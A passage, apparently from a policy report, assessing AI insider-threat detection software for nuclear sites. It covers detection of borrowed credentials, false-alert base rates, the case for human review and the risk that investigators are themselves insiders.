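| Using a colleague's credentials for a restricted closet only | Most | Most | Most | None |
| Using a colleague's credentials for the building and the closet | None | None | Most | Most |
| Moving towards the reactor bay (early warning) | Not tested | Most | Most | None |
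| Watching the fuel store | Difficult to detect | Difficult | Difficult | None |
| Testing the fuel store's alarms | Not tested | Difficult | Difficult | None |

The perfect results are the least impressive, because an ordinary badge system also refuses people without permission. Detecting borrowed credentials is harder because the badge is valid. The first tool began to detect full use of a colleague's credentials in the third period, when it had far more data, but the researchers didn't establish that the extra data caused the improvement. The second tool's failures show that success with one product doesn't carry over to another.

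Williams and colleagues don't quantify "most" or report a false alert rate. Without these figures, a site can't estimate how many innocent employees the software would flag. Its staff would also have to distinguish an insider from a student working late before an exam.

Even very accurate software would flag mostly innocent people. Baweja and colleagues cite an experiment in which an algorithm classified anomalies in a simulated research reactor with 99% accuracy, but warn that such accuracy can still fail when insiders are rare. Suppose a site has 500 employees who each work 250 days a year, and one of them does something malicious on one day. Software that flags 99% of malicious days and 1% of innocent ones would raise about 1,250 false alerts a year, or five every working day, and only about one alert in 1,260 would be true.

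Baweja and colleagues want a person to investigate every alert about behaviour before anyone acts on it. They also oppose using AI to predict who will become an insider, because there are too few known cases to learn from and false accusations do a lot of harm. The software may flag cultural differences or neurodivergent behaviour as threats, so they recommend that several people from different backgrounds review its alerts.

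As with face matches, the investigator needs evidence that the software didn't use. A supervisor might know that someone flagged for entering a laboratory at midnight was running an experiment, and equipment records could show whether the experiment took place.

An investigator may also have reasons to dismiss a true warning. In 2009, Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. Bunn and Sagan recount that he had openly defended suicide bombers to colleagues and supervisors for years. Removing an officer was slow and difficult, the army needed psychiatrists, and all his official evaluations were positive. An AI alert would have warned his superiors again without giving them a stronger incentive to act.

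The person who investigates these alerts could be an insider too. Baweja and colleagues warn that someone could use behaviour monitoring to harass a colleague or take revenge. Eggers and Sample note that corrupted data could hide an insider's behaviour from the software. An alert about an alarm-station operator should therefore go to someone outside the guard force who cannot change the monitoring system and must record a reason for dismissing the alert.
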